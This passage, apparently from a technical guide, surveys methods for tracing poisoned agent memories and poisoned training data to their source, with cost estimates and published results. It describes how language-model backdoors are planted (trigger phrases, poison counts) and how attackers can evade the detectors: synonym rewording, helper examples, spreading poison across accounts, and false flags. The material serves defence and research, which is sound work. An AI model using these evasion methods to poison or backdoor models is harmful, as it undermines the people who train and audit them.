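DREAM flags entries whose score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. It then lowers their retrieval weight, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an entry's similarity to the request. After several rounds, a flagged entry rarely ranks high enough to reach the prompt. Entries that pass the test and have proved useful in past tasks regain their weight.

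DREAM singles out individual entries, but it weakens them instead of deleting them and does not test whether they caused a failure. It suppressed the known attacks well. On a health records agent using GPT-5.4-mini, AgentPoison's success rate fell from 100% to 2%, while accuracy on ordinary requests rose from 71% to 85%. MINJA's success rate fell from 91% to 2% on the same agent and from 91% to 12% on a general question-answering agent, where simply having a language model screen the retrieved memories reduced it to zero.

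The flagged entries would be a poor guide to which entries are poisoned. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 21% of all entries fall below the threshold, or more than 200 in a store of 1,000, while Liu and colleagues' default attack plants only four. Their plots show harmless entries keeping weights close to 1, so the suppression may be more selective than the threshold suggests. But under the published update rule, even an unflagged entry loses weight if it has not proved useful often enough, which could weaken correct memories that the agent seldom needs.

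It is also unclear why the score works. The coherence term always rises and falls with s, so it ranks entries in the same order and cannot separate poisoned from clean ones any better than s does. Yet Liu and colleagues report that s overlaps heavily between poisoned and clean entries, while coherence differs clearly. The method also needs tuning, since they used six times as much noise for the question-answering agent as for the health records agent, and lower levels often failed to stop attacks on the question-answering agent.

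*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) describes another method that needs no failure event. The method rejects a new entry if its embedding is unusually close to those of recent requests, because poisoned entries are retrieved only if they resemble a request. Replacing words in poisoned entries with synonyms let them past the check, and they were still retrieved almost as often.

An investigator can also run replays on the entries that DREAM weakens most, since these may be poisoned. The operator should save a copy of the store before running DREAM, because the new weights change what the agent retrieves.

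## Finding poisoned training examples by retraining

The direct way to test whether a group of training examples caused a failure is to retrain the model without them and repeat the request. This is a removal test in which every replay requires a training run.

An inclusion test needs clean data as well as the suspect examples, because a language model trained on only ten documents could not write a sentence. The investigator therefore adds the suspects to examples from a trusted source. Training starts from random weights, and two runs on the same examples can produce different models, so the investigator should repeat the decisive tests with several random seeds.

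### Why single examples rarely matter

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, trained image classifiers on random subsets of a poisoned training set. Of its 50,000 small pictures, 50 had a red square and the attacker's label, to make the trained model give that label to any picture with the square. Leaving out up to half of the pictures at random did not weaken the attack. It faded only in subsets between a half and a tenth of the original size, which contain about 25 to 5 poisoned pictures.

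With all 50 poisoned pictures in place, no single one was necessary, and one alone would have had little effect. Testing them individually therefore fails, whether by removing one picture or by adding one. In a version with 20 poisoned pictures, Lin and colleagues retrained the model 39 times, leaving out a different picture each time. Removing a poisoned picture often had almost as little effect as removing a clean one.

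Language models show a similar pattern. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with the opening of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

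At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet poisoning them took about the same number of documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set, gave a similar result. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned ones needed.

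Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex behaviours may need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish behaviour survives the safety training that normally follows. Attacks also needed more poisoned documents when many of them fell in the same training batch. Reshuffling the data before retraining could therefore change the result, so it is safer to keep the original order and leave gaps where the removed documents were.

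### What it would cost to find 250 documents

If a training set has a billion documents and 250 are poisoned, there are about 2⁵⁸³⁸ possible sets of poisoned documents. Identifying the right set takes at least about 5,800 yes-or-no tests, and each test requires a training run.

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The largest models in the study have 13 billion parameters and were trained on 260 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²² operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 14,000 hours. At $2 an hour, one run would cost about $28,000, and 5,800 runs would cost more than $160 million.

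No practical search would reach that minimum, because the poison takes effect only above some threshold. Ordinary pooled testing assumes that one poisoned item makes a pool positive. If the behaviour needs 200 poisoned documents, a pool containing only 199 of them tests negative, and the decoder marks all 199 as clean. Halving the data fails for the same reason, since each random half contains about 125 poisoned documents, too few to reproduce the failure.

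Threshold group testing allows for this, but the signal from each document is weak. Suppose the investigator trains each model on a random 80% of the documents. The samples contain 200 poisoned documents on average, so about half of the models fail. Including a particular poisoned document raises the chance of failure by only about six percentage points. By a rough calculation, finding nearly all 250 poisoned documents takes about 25,000 training runs. The investigator also needs a good guess at the threshold to choose the sample size, because almost none of the models would fail with 50% samples.

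### The average marginal effect

Lin and colleagues avoid guessing the threshold by training on subsets of many different sizes. They measure the *average marginal effect* (AME) of each example, which is the average change in the bad behaviour when that example joins a random subset:

AME(i) = average of [ U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ].

Here U(S) is the score that a model trained on S gives to the bad answer. Most of the average comes from subsets near the threshold, because adding one example to a much smaller or larger subset barely changes the score.

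1. Pick an inclusion probability p at random from a short list, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.
2. Put each example in the subset with probability p, and train a model on the subset.
3. Record the model's score for the bad answer.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are M models.
5. Fit the M scores with LASSO, the sparse regression used for graded pools, and read off the examples with large positive coefficients.

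The regression assigns an example the value 1/(p√v) if it was in the subset and −1/((1 − p)√v) if it was not, instead of 1 and 0. Here v is the average of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the list. For the list above, √v is about 2.28, so in a subset drawn with p = 0.2, an included example gets 2.19 and an excluded one −0.55. These values average to zero and give every p equal weight. With enough models, each coefficient multiplied by √v equals the example's AME. If p can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the AME is the Shapley value.

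If only k of the N examples have any effect, the method needs O(k log N) models, while the best earlier method for estimating Shapley values needed O(N log log N). The guarantee holds approximately if the other examples have small effects. The guarantee does not specify the constant in front of k log N or the right LASSO penalty, so the penalty was chosen by cross-validation, which tests each choice on models left out of the fit.

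The method also uses "knockoffs" to limit false positives. For every real example, it adds a dummy to the regression, whose presence or absence is drawn in the same way. The dummies are not used in training, so any large coefficient they receive is due to chance. The method flags a real example only if its coefficient exceeds its dummy's by a margin that chance rarely produces.

### Results on poisoned data

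Lin and colleagues ran experiments on pictures, handwriting and book reviews. In some they searched for individual examples, and in others for *sources*, such as all the reviews from a group of users. The numbers of models are calculated from the multiples of k log₂ N that they report.

| Data | Units searched | Poisoned units | Models trained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures, subtle changes | 4,960 pictures | 10 | About 980 | 96% | 100% |
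| CIFAR-10 pictures, red square | 50,000 pictures | 50 | About 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
| The same, with faster training | 50,000 pictures | 50 | About 18,700 | 98% | 87% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,578 writers | 10 | About 1,900 | 100% | 79% |
| ImageNet pictures, faster training | 5,025 web sources | 5 | 739 | 100% | 78% |
| Book reviews, faster training | 1,000 user groups | 11 | About 2,600 | 99% | 97% |

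Precision was high throughout, so an investigator could treat a flag as strong evidence that an example was poisoned. Recall was less reliable, at only 54% on the red-square pictures. Deleting the flagged pictures would leave 23 poisoned ones in the training set. The attack still worked with as few as 5 to 25, so the deletion might not stop it.

"Faster training" means fine-tuning the poisoned model briefly on each subset instead of training a new model from scratch. On the red-square pictures, this cut the time per model from 108.5 seconds to 7.9. The 12,500 models trained from scratch would take about 16 days on one machine, and the 18,700 faster ones about 41 hours. Faster training gives noisier results. With 20 poisoned pictures and about 2,500 models, recall was 59% when training from scratch and under 1% with faster training, which needed about 15,000 models to reach 65%.

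The subsets do not depend on the failure under investigation, so investigators can reuse the same models for many complaints. Running 40 complaints through all 739 ImageNet models took 22 minutes on one graphics processor. The method can also tell attacks apart. When three attacks with different triggers had each poisoned 20 pictures, it found the pictures behind a given failure with 96–97% precision and 66–90% recall.

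The billion-document example would require about 60,000 training runs even with the smallest multiple used in these experiments. The method suits training sets with tens of thousands of entries and models that train in minutes.

The *datamodels* method, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, also trains many models on random subsets and fits a sparse linear function, which predicts a model's output from the list of included examples. All the subsets for one fit contain the same fraction of the data, and that fraction greatly affects how much of the poison a search finds. When Lin and colleagues fixed the inclusion probability of their own method at one half, recall fell to 3% on the red-square pictures, because half of the poison was still enough for the attack. An investigator using datamodels would therefore need to try several fractions.

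### Partitioning by effect on the weights

Random subsets scatter the poisoned examples, so a search needs far fewer tests if it can first gather them into one group. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) does this by splitting the training set according to each example's effect on the model's weights.

1. For each example, calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would shift if the model forgot it. The calculation replaces the example's label with equal probabilities for all the possible answers and takes the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change in weights.
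2. Divide the examples into two clusters with similar shifts.
3. Approximately unlearn one cluster. This means fine-tuning the model until it gives equal probabilities on that cluster, while keeping its answers on the other training data.
4. Repeat the failed input. If the model is at least as confident of the bad answer as before, clear the cluster.
5. Test the other cluster in the same way if necessary, then split the examples that remain under suspicion and return to step 3.
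6. Stop when no further cluster can be cleared, and accuse what is left.

Each unlearning step starts from the original model, so a cluster found to be clean is no longer a suspect but is still included in later tests. In one test on CIFAR-10, the poisoned model gave the bad answer a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean cluster raised this to 98%, while unlearning a poisoned one lowered it to 0.1%.

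This procedure can handle a threshold as long as the clustering in step 2 keeps the poisoned examples together, because unlearning all of them takes the model below it. If the clustering split them, each part might look harmless because the other part would keep the attack working.

Shan and colleagues tested six types of attack. In three, the attacker also changes the labels of the poisoned examples. In the other three, the attacker makes small changes to the examples but leaves their labels correct. The table gives one result for each type, averaged over 1,000 failure events.

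| Attack | Training examples | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (a yellow square) | 1,281,167 pictures | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan (an optimised patch) | 2,622,000 faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical (a pair of glasses) | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope (labels correct) | 1,281,167 pictures | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew (labels correct) | 1,281,167 pictures | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
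| Malware disguised as safe software (labels correct) | 600,000 programs | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

Precision and recall were both lowest for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, at 98.4% and 96.8%. That search took about 11 rounds of splitting, compared with three for BadNet on the same dataset. All the times are for one graphics processor, but using five machines cut the longest search to 50 minutes. The poisoned examples that the method missed seem to have had little effect. Removing the missed glasses pictures before training lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned pictures.

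The method can also indicate that poison was not the cause. If neither cluster can be cleared in the first round, it treats the failure as an ordinary error or as the result of a manipulated input. In the tests, it was correct on all 2,000 manipulated inputs and all 500 ordinary errors.

### Attempts to defeat Poison Forensics

Shan and colleagues also tested the method against attackers who fully understood it. The attackers moved poisoned examples closer to clean ones, split the poison into two groups, combined two triggers, or added harmless "helper" examples to fill the gap between poisoned and clean data. The helpers reduced precision the most. In the Trojan test, adding 10,000 of them lowered precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 99.8% to 21%. This result does not match the paper's summary, which puts the largest loss from any countermeasure at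 less than 4%.

An attacker could also create a "false flag", a failure constructed to make the method identify an innocent data supplier as the source of the poison. Shan and colleagues do not solve this problem, and they recommend that a person confirm any accusation.

Later work found that Poison Forensics can wrongly flag many clean pictures even when the attacker isn't clever. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested it on about 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures spread very unevenly across the classes. They poisoned 10% of the pictures, and the attacker's label belonged to one of the large classes. The method flagged all the poisoned pictures but also 18.9% of the clean ones, so only about 37% of the flagged pictures were poisoned. This happened because clean pictures with the attacker's label also push the model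 towards that label, and a large class has many of them.

In the BadNet, Trojan and glasses tests, 10% of the training data was poisoned, but a clustering method that splits the data in two may not isolate a group that makes up only 0.00016% of it. Shan and colleagues also tested only image and malware classifiers. Their unlearning step fine-tunes on all the training data, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

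### Tracing participants in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, or *clients*, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, the clients train it on their own examples, and the server combines the changes they send back. An investigator can search for malicious clients, perhaps 20 among 100, instead of poisoned examples among tens of thousands.

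FLForensics, the method of Jia and colleagues, does this without retraining. The server saves the model and every client's changes at regular intervals during training. After a failure with input x and bad answer y, client i gets the score

sᵢ = −Σ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾,

summed over the saved rounds. Here wₜ is the model in round t, gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the client's change to it, and αₜ is the size of the server's step. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that makes the bad answer less likely, so a client that pushed the model the other way gets a positive score.

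Honest clients with many examples of the attacker's label can also score highly, as in the unbalanced CIFAR-10 test. The server therefore calculates a second score, sᵢ′, for a random input with the same label. This input is unrelated to the attack, so only the honest clients should score highly on it.

FLForensics clusters the clients by both scores and sets aside the clusters whose average first score is not positive. It then flags as malicious each remaining cluster whose ratio of second to first score is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining clusters combined. Suppose 20 malicious clients each have a first score of 5 and a second score of 1, and 10 honest clients each score 4 on both. The combined ratio is 60/140, or 0.43. The malicious clients' ratio is 0.2 and the honest clients' ratio is 1, so the method flags only the malicious clients.

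At least one cluster always falls at or below the overall ratio, so the method can implicate someone even when there was no attack. Jia and colleagues propose a separate check based on the same scores, which recognised 96% of attacked inputs and 98% of ordinary errors.

Across three attacks and five datasets, FLForensics classified 95–100% of clients correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of malicious ones. When each malicious client attacked in only 20% of rounds, the method missed 35% of them, but the attack's success rate also fell from 68% to 20%. An adapted version that treats each training example as a client wrongly flagged 0.8% of the clean images in the unbalanced dataset.

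The main drawback is storage. The CIFAR-10 test needed 15 gigabytes for 100 clients and 150 saved rounds, or about one megabyte per client per round. For a model with 13 billion parameters at two bytes each, records for the same number of clients and rounds would take about 390 terabytes.

### Group testing of clients

A client's changes can reveal its private data, so many systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of a group's changes. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) adapts pooled testing to this restriction by putting clients in overlapping groups. The server tests each group's combined model and works out from the results which clients are malicious.

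For example, five clients might form two groups, with clients 1, 2 and 4 in the first and clients 2, 3 and 5 in the second. If only the first group tests positive, clients 2, 3 and 5 are clean, and clients 1 and 4 are suspects. The server never sees the changes of fewer than three clients at a time.

The server tests each group of clients by measuring the accuracy of the group's combined model on a small set of trusted examples and computing a one-number summary of the model's weights. It then clusters the groups by these two measurements and treats the most accurate cluster as clean. A decoder borrowed from error-correcting codes allows for some wrong test results. Each test only combines changes that the clients have already calculated, so it requires some extra communication but no retraining.

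The search fails if every group contains a malicious client, because no clean group is left to clear anyone. A few malicious clients can be enough. If eight clients formed the six pools in the earlier worked example, three malicious clients placed at random would contaminate all six pools 5% of the time, and four would do so 39% of the time. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore set a limit on this probability and look for the grouping that tolerates the most malicious clients within it.

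### When searching by source becomes affordable

Ordinary training data also has sources, such as websites, suppliers or user accounts. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one website, the investigator can remove whole websites in each test, and the threshold no longer matters because removing that website removes all the poisoned documents.

The table shows how much this saves, using the earlier estimate of $28,000 for one training run of a 13-billion-parameter model.

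| Units searched | Number of units | Poisoned units | Fewest tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 billion | 250 | About 5,800 | $160 million |
| Websites | 1 million | 5 | 93 | $2.6 million |
| Websites | 1 million | 1 | 20 | $560,000 |
| Suppliers | 10,000 | 1 | 14 | $390,000 |
| Suppliers | 100 | 1 | 7 | $200,000 |

A company that has spent far more than this on a model might pay for 14 runs, but is unlikely to pay for 5,800. If each run of a fine-tuning job costs $100, 14 runs cost $1,400, which most operators could afford.

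The ImageNet experiment shows that this works on real data. Its 1.2 million pictures came from 5,025 web sources, and 739 models were enough to find most of the five poisoned sources. Lin and colleagues also searched for poisoned reviewers in two stages, first among groups of 1,000 and then among individual reviewers in the suspect groups. Using the same 1,500 models for both stages, they found 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false positives. When they searched all 300,000 reviewers directly with that many models, they found none.

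Small models might reduce the cost further, because 250 documents poisoned both the 600-million-parameter models and the largest ones. Training one small model costs about $60 on the same assumptions. The investigator could divide the sources into 22 groups of about 12 billion tokens and train a small model on each. If one model shows the failure, nine more runs would identify the supplier among the roughly 455 in that group, with trusted text replacing the sources left out of each run. The 31 runs would cost less than $2,000 in total. Souly and colleagues did not try this, and it would not work for a behaviour that only a large model can learn.

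Splitting the data into *shards*, or fixed portions, helps only if each source stays in one shard. If the developer randomly assigns a billion documents to 1,000 shards, the 250 poisoned ones end up in about 220 of them. Finding those shards would take a lot of computation, and deleting them would discard over a fifth of the data. Keeping sources together also lets a developer train a separate small model on each shard in advance. When a failure occurs, the investigator can give the same input to every shard's model and see which ones fail, without retraining.

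An attacker can make the search harder by spreading the poisoned documents across many accounts. If 250 accounts each post one poisoned document, finding them all among a million accounts takes at least about 3,350 training runs.

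## Finding poisoned training examples without retraining

Searches that retrain the model can take thousands of training runs, so researchers have looked for ways to find poisoned examples using only the existing model. Influence methods start from a recorded failure and use gradients to estimate how much each training example contributed to it. Outlier methods look for examples whose internal representations (the lists of numbers a model computes on the way to its answer) differ from those of similar examples. These methods don't need a recorded failure.

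### The influence formula

An influence function estimates what leave-one-out retraining would show. Suppose a model gives the bad answer y to the request x. In the form used by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of the training example z on that failure is

I(z) = ∇L(x, y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, which is low when the model finds an answer probable.

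- **∇L(z)** is the gradient for the training example. It gives the change in the loss on z as each weight increases, and training on z moves the weights in the opposite direction.
- **H**, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives. It measures how sharply the average training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse turns the push from one example into the change in weights that remains after the other examples have pushed back.
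- **∇L(x, y)** is the gradient for the failure. It converts that change in weights into a change in the loss on the bad answer.

A positive score means removing z should make the bad answer less probable. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in loss.

Suppose a toy model has a weight w that affects its answer only when a request contains a trigger. A higher w makes the bad answer more likely. Ten of the 1,000 training examples contain the trigger. One is poisoned and has a target of 1 for w, and the other nine are clean and have a target of 0. If the loss on each is half the squared distance between w and its target, training sets w to the average target, 0.1.

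The poisoned example's gradient is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The failure has the same target, so its gradient is also −0.9. Only ten examples in 1,000 depend on w, so H is 0.01. The poisoned example's influence is −0.9 × 100 × −0.9 = 81, while each clean example with the trigger scores −9 and all the others score zero. Removing the poisoned example is predicted to raise the loss by 81/1,000 = 0.081. Retraining without it would set w to 0 and raise the loss by 0.095, so the estimate is fairly close.

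### Why single scores are small and unstable

Redundant poison spreads the influence thinly. The table shows what happens in the toy model as more of the ten trigger examples are poisoned.

| Poisoned examples among the ten | Influence of each | Rise in loss after removing one | Rise in loss after removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.029 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.495 |

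With nine poisoned examples, the model fits the bad answer so well that each example's gradient is almost zero. Their nine scores together predict a rise of 0.009, less than 2% of the actual effect of removing them all. The poisoned examples still rank first in the toy model because no clean example has a positive score. In a language model, the scores of clean examples scatter around zero, so poisoned examples with such small scores can be hard to tell apart from clean ones.

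Some of this scatter comes from chance events in training. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small digit classifier twice on the same data, swapping the order of two examples. One of them had high influence when the model saw it early and much less when the model saw it later. An investigator who scores only one training run may therefore flag different examples depending on which run it is.

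The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks rarely meet this condition and that the usual corrections to H move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

Text length can also distort the ranking. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, which can push them up the list regardless of their content. Many methods therefore use cosine similarity, which compares the direction of gradients and ignores their size. But cosine similarity gives a single name more weight in a very short text, and Sindlinger and colleagues found fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." among the sentences ranked most influential for facts.

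### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it exactly. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains that EK-FAC also treats the inputs to a layer as independent of the gradients coming back through it. These assumptions let EK-FAC replace H with much smaller tables for each layer. Leaving H out and comparing the gradients directly takes the least computation.

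The gradients are also too large to store. At four bytes per number, one gradient of a 7-billion-weight model takes 28 gigabytes, and gradients for 5,000 examples would take 140 terabytes. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix. This random projection roughly preserves similarities between gradients. TRAK then approximates the curvature in the smaller space as GᵀG, where each row of G is one example's shrunken gradient, and averages the results over several trained models. With n examples, k numbers per shrunken gradient and M models, the computation grows as M(nk² + k³).

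A larger k gives better estimates but takes more storage. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces the storage by saving each layer's projected gradient, which is a table, as two short lists whose product approximates it. It compared 1,000 outputs with 233,000 training examples in 7 seconds. An earlier method, LoGRA, took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. The largest test of LoRIF used a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

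*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) simplified LoRIF by ignoring curvature and using only the model's last four blocks of layers. The team stored 64 numbers per layer for each example instead of 1,024, and processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight data-centre processors, which would cost about $16 at $2 per processor-hour.

TracIn avoids H in another way, by using copies of the model saved during training. It adds up the similarity between the two gradients at each of these checkpoints:

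TracIn(z) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(x, y; wₜ) · ∇L(z; wₜ).

Here wₜ is the saved model at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the size of the training step. Including early checkpoints helps with redundant poison, because the model has not yet learned the bad answer and every poisoned example still has a large gradient. But the developer must have saved the checkpoints, and each one requires another pass through the training data. LESS is a version of TracIn for language models that uses projected gradients and cosine similarity.

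### Tests on poisoned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on data that contained harmful answers, a backdoor or false facts. Their method, RepT, takes the model's representation of the last prompt token, adds the gradient with respect to the representation at the first response token, and ranks training examples by their similarity to the failure. It doesn't use gradients with respect to the weights.

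For each ranking, the table shows the share of the top k examples that are poisoned, where k is the total number of poisoned examples. Precision and recall are therefore equal.

| Method | Harmful answers (250 of 5,000) | Backdoor (250 of 5,000) | False facts (100 of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Influence functions | 10–23% | 4–6% | 28–43% |
| TracIn with normalised gradients | 19–24% | 5–7% | 24–32% |
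| LESS | 24–29% | 5–8% | 18–26% |
| RepT | 97–99% | Over 99% | 88–98% |

The gradient methods did about as well as chance on the backdoor. RepT was also fast. For a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned through a small set of added weights, it took 22 minutes, compared with 34 minutes for LESS and 20 hours for influence functions. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, RepT took 26 minutes and LESS took 140 hours.

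However, the backdoor test was easy for RepT because every poisoned prompt and every failing request began with the letters "TY". An investigator who noticed those letters could have found all 250 examples with a text search, which Li and colleagues did not include in the comparison. The paper's results for LESS also vary. On harmful answers with the same model, 43% of its first 100 examples were poisoned in one comparison and 85% in another.

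Panda and colleagues used subtler poison, adding 50 instructions with slanted answers about Joe Biden to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their method, f-INE, collects gradient similarities at 100 checkpoints and scores each example by how clearly these similarities differ between batches with and without it. The top 20% of its ranking contained over 60% of the poisoned instructions, compared with 44% for LESS. A reviewer would have to read roughly 200 examples to find about 30 of the 50 poisoned ones. Its scores also varied 64% less between training runs than LESS's did.

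Some failures share no words with the data that caused them. Models fine-tuned on insecure code can begin to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of such answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 87% of the time (chance would be 50%) in a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, but only 60% of the time in a Qwen model. The gradients contain a trace of the cause, but deleting individual examples based on these scores would remove a lot of harmless code.

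A single bad answer may be a poor starting point for tracing a broad change in behaviour like this, because influence scores tend to favour examples that resemble the answer's wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a direction in the model's representations that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil". The simplest version measures how far each training example points in that direction. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. At those speeds, a million examples would take 16 hours instead of 13 days.

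All these methods need access to the model's weights or internal representations. *Daunce* (2025) describes a method that works on closed models. For requests that set off a backdoor in GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, the training examples the method ranked highest consistently included poisoned ones, although the paper shows only a small sample of cases.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

*DATE-LM*, a benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) for methods that trace behaviour to training data, includes several alternatives that need little compute. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then repeated the test with some clean examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as harmful requests followed by a refusal. The table gives the average precision of each method's ranking, where 1 is perfect, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

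| Method | Ordinary clean examples | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Simply comparing representations did better than the gradient methods in both tests, and the look-alikes barely affected the classifier. But a safety classifier detects harmful content, so it would help little with a plausible false statement like the one about Tim Cook.

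For false facts, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training examples, such as Microsoft with Google, to make the relevant examples harder to find by matching words. They then measured what share of the relevant examples each method ranked in its top 50. BM25, a standard text search that scores shared words, found 31%, while representation similarity and gradient similarity each found 63%. Text search is therefore a reasonable first step when the bad answer probably repeats the wording of the planted text, but not when the attacker has reworded that text.

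Results on pretraining data are weaker. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models from scratch with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and studied only facts that a model learned with those sentences but not without them. Even so, at most 35% of the ten sentences that influence methods ranked highest contained both halves, and at most 26% did when the training data was Wikipedia. Most of the others in the Wikipedia test mentioned only one half. In a grammar test on words such as "himself", BM25 found relevant sentences every time, compared with 30% for the best influence method.

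Some of the other sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, but they are false leads for someone looking for planted text. The models were also small, and each result comes from a single training run.

Scale is the main obstacle for large training sets. Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much arithmetic as training on all of them once. For the 13-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, this would cost about $28,000, compared with $160 million for retraining. But if 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, even the top 0.01% of the ranking contains 100,000 documents. The experiments above used much higher shares of poisoned examples, roughly 1% to 10% in most cases and half in the test on insecure code.

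Different methods also rank training examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. An operator who plans to accuse a data supplier should therefore check that more than one kind of method identifies the same examples.

### Looking for examples that stand apart

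Two methods from 2018 look for poison in the representations of an image classifier. Spectral signatures, introduced by Brandon Tran and colleagues, works on one label at a time:

1. Collect the model's representations of all the training images with that label.
2. Subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its distance along that direction, and remove the images with the highest scores.

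This assumes that the trigger shifts the poisoned images far enough in one direction to account for most of the variation.

Activation clustering, from Bryant Chen and colleagues, splits the model's representations of the examples under each label into two clusters and flags an unusually small cluster as suspect. It assumes that the model uses different features to classify a real dog and a poisoned example labelled "dog", so that their representations form separate clusters, and that the poisoned cluster is the smaller one.

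An attacker who knows about these methods can break both assumptions, for example by planting extra images that contain the trigger but have correct labels. The model then has to combine the trigger with other signs, and the two groups overlap. Even attacks that were not designed to evade detection often got past the defenses in tests by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. The table shows how often the model correctly classified images with a trigger after the researchers deleted the suspected examples and retrained it. The original models classified about 87% of ordinary images correctly.

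| Attack | No deletion | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poisoned | 13% | 13% | 14% |
| Correct labels, 1.5% poisoned | 76% | 83% | 85% |
| Correct labels, 5% poisoned | 42% | 51% | 86% |

### Why a planted pattern can look natural

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that these failures ultimately occur because nobody has an exact description of ordinary photographs. Statistical methods can find planted data when they have such a description of the clean data, but without one they cannot distinguish a trigger from other features, such as ears or grass.

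They demonstrate this by pasting hats onto pictures of cats in a large image collection, leaving the labels correct. A model trained on the collection tends to label a picture as a cat when someone adds a hat to it. But the same collection could have come about innocently, if people had photographed their cats in hats. No method can tell which happened from the pictures and labels alone.

Training data can contain a pattern that acts just like a backdoor even though nobody planted it. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the unmodified collection label the whole picture "tennis ball".

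It follows that every detection method has to assume something about the attack or the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on examples with some feature, when k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

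A successful attack has to raise this score from low with no poisoned examples to high with all of them, so s(k) must be large somewhere in between. If a natural feature were even stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, so a defender would have good reason to find it first.

To measure strength, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a small image set and used datamodels to estimate how each example affected the others. They then searched for the group whose members reinforced one another most. Removing the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples restored accuracy on triggered images to 83–85% in all eight attacks they tried. With 1.5% of the images poisoned, at least 85% of the deleted images were clean, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by only one to three percentage points. An earlier method, which looks for examples that don't help the model on the rest of the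 data, did slightly better on six attacks but reached only 71% on one of the other two.

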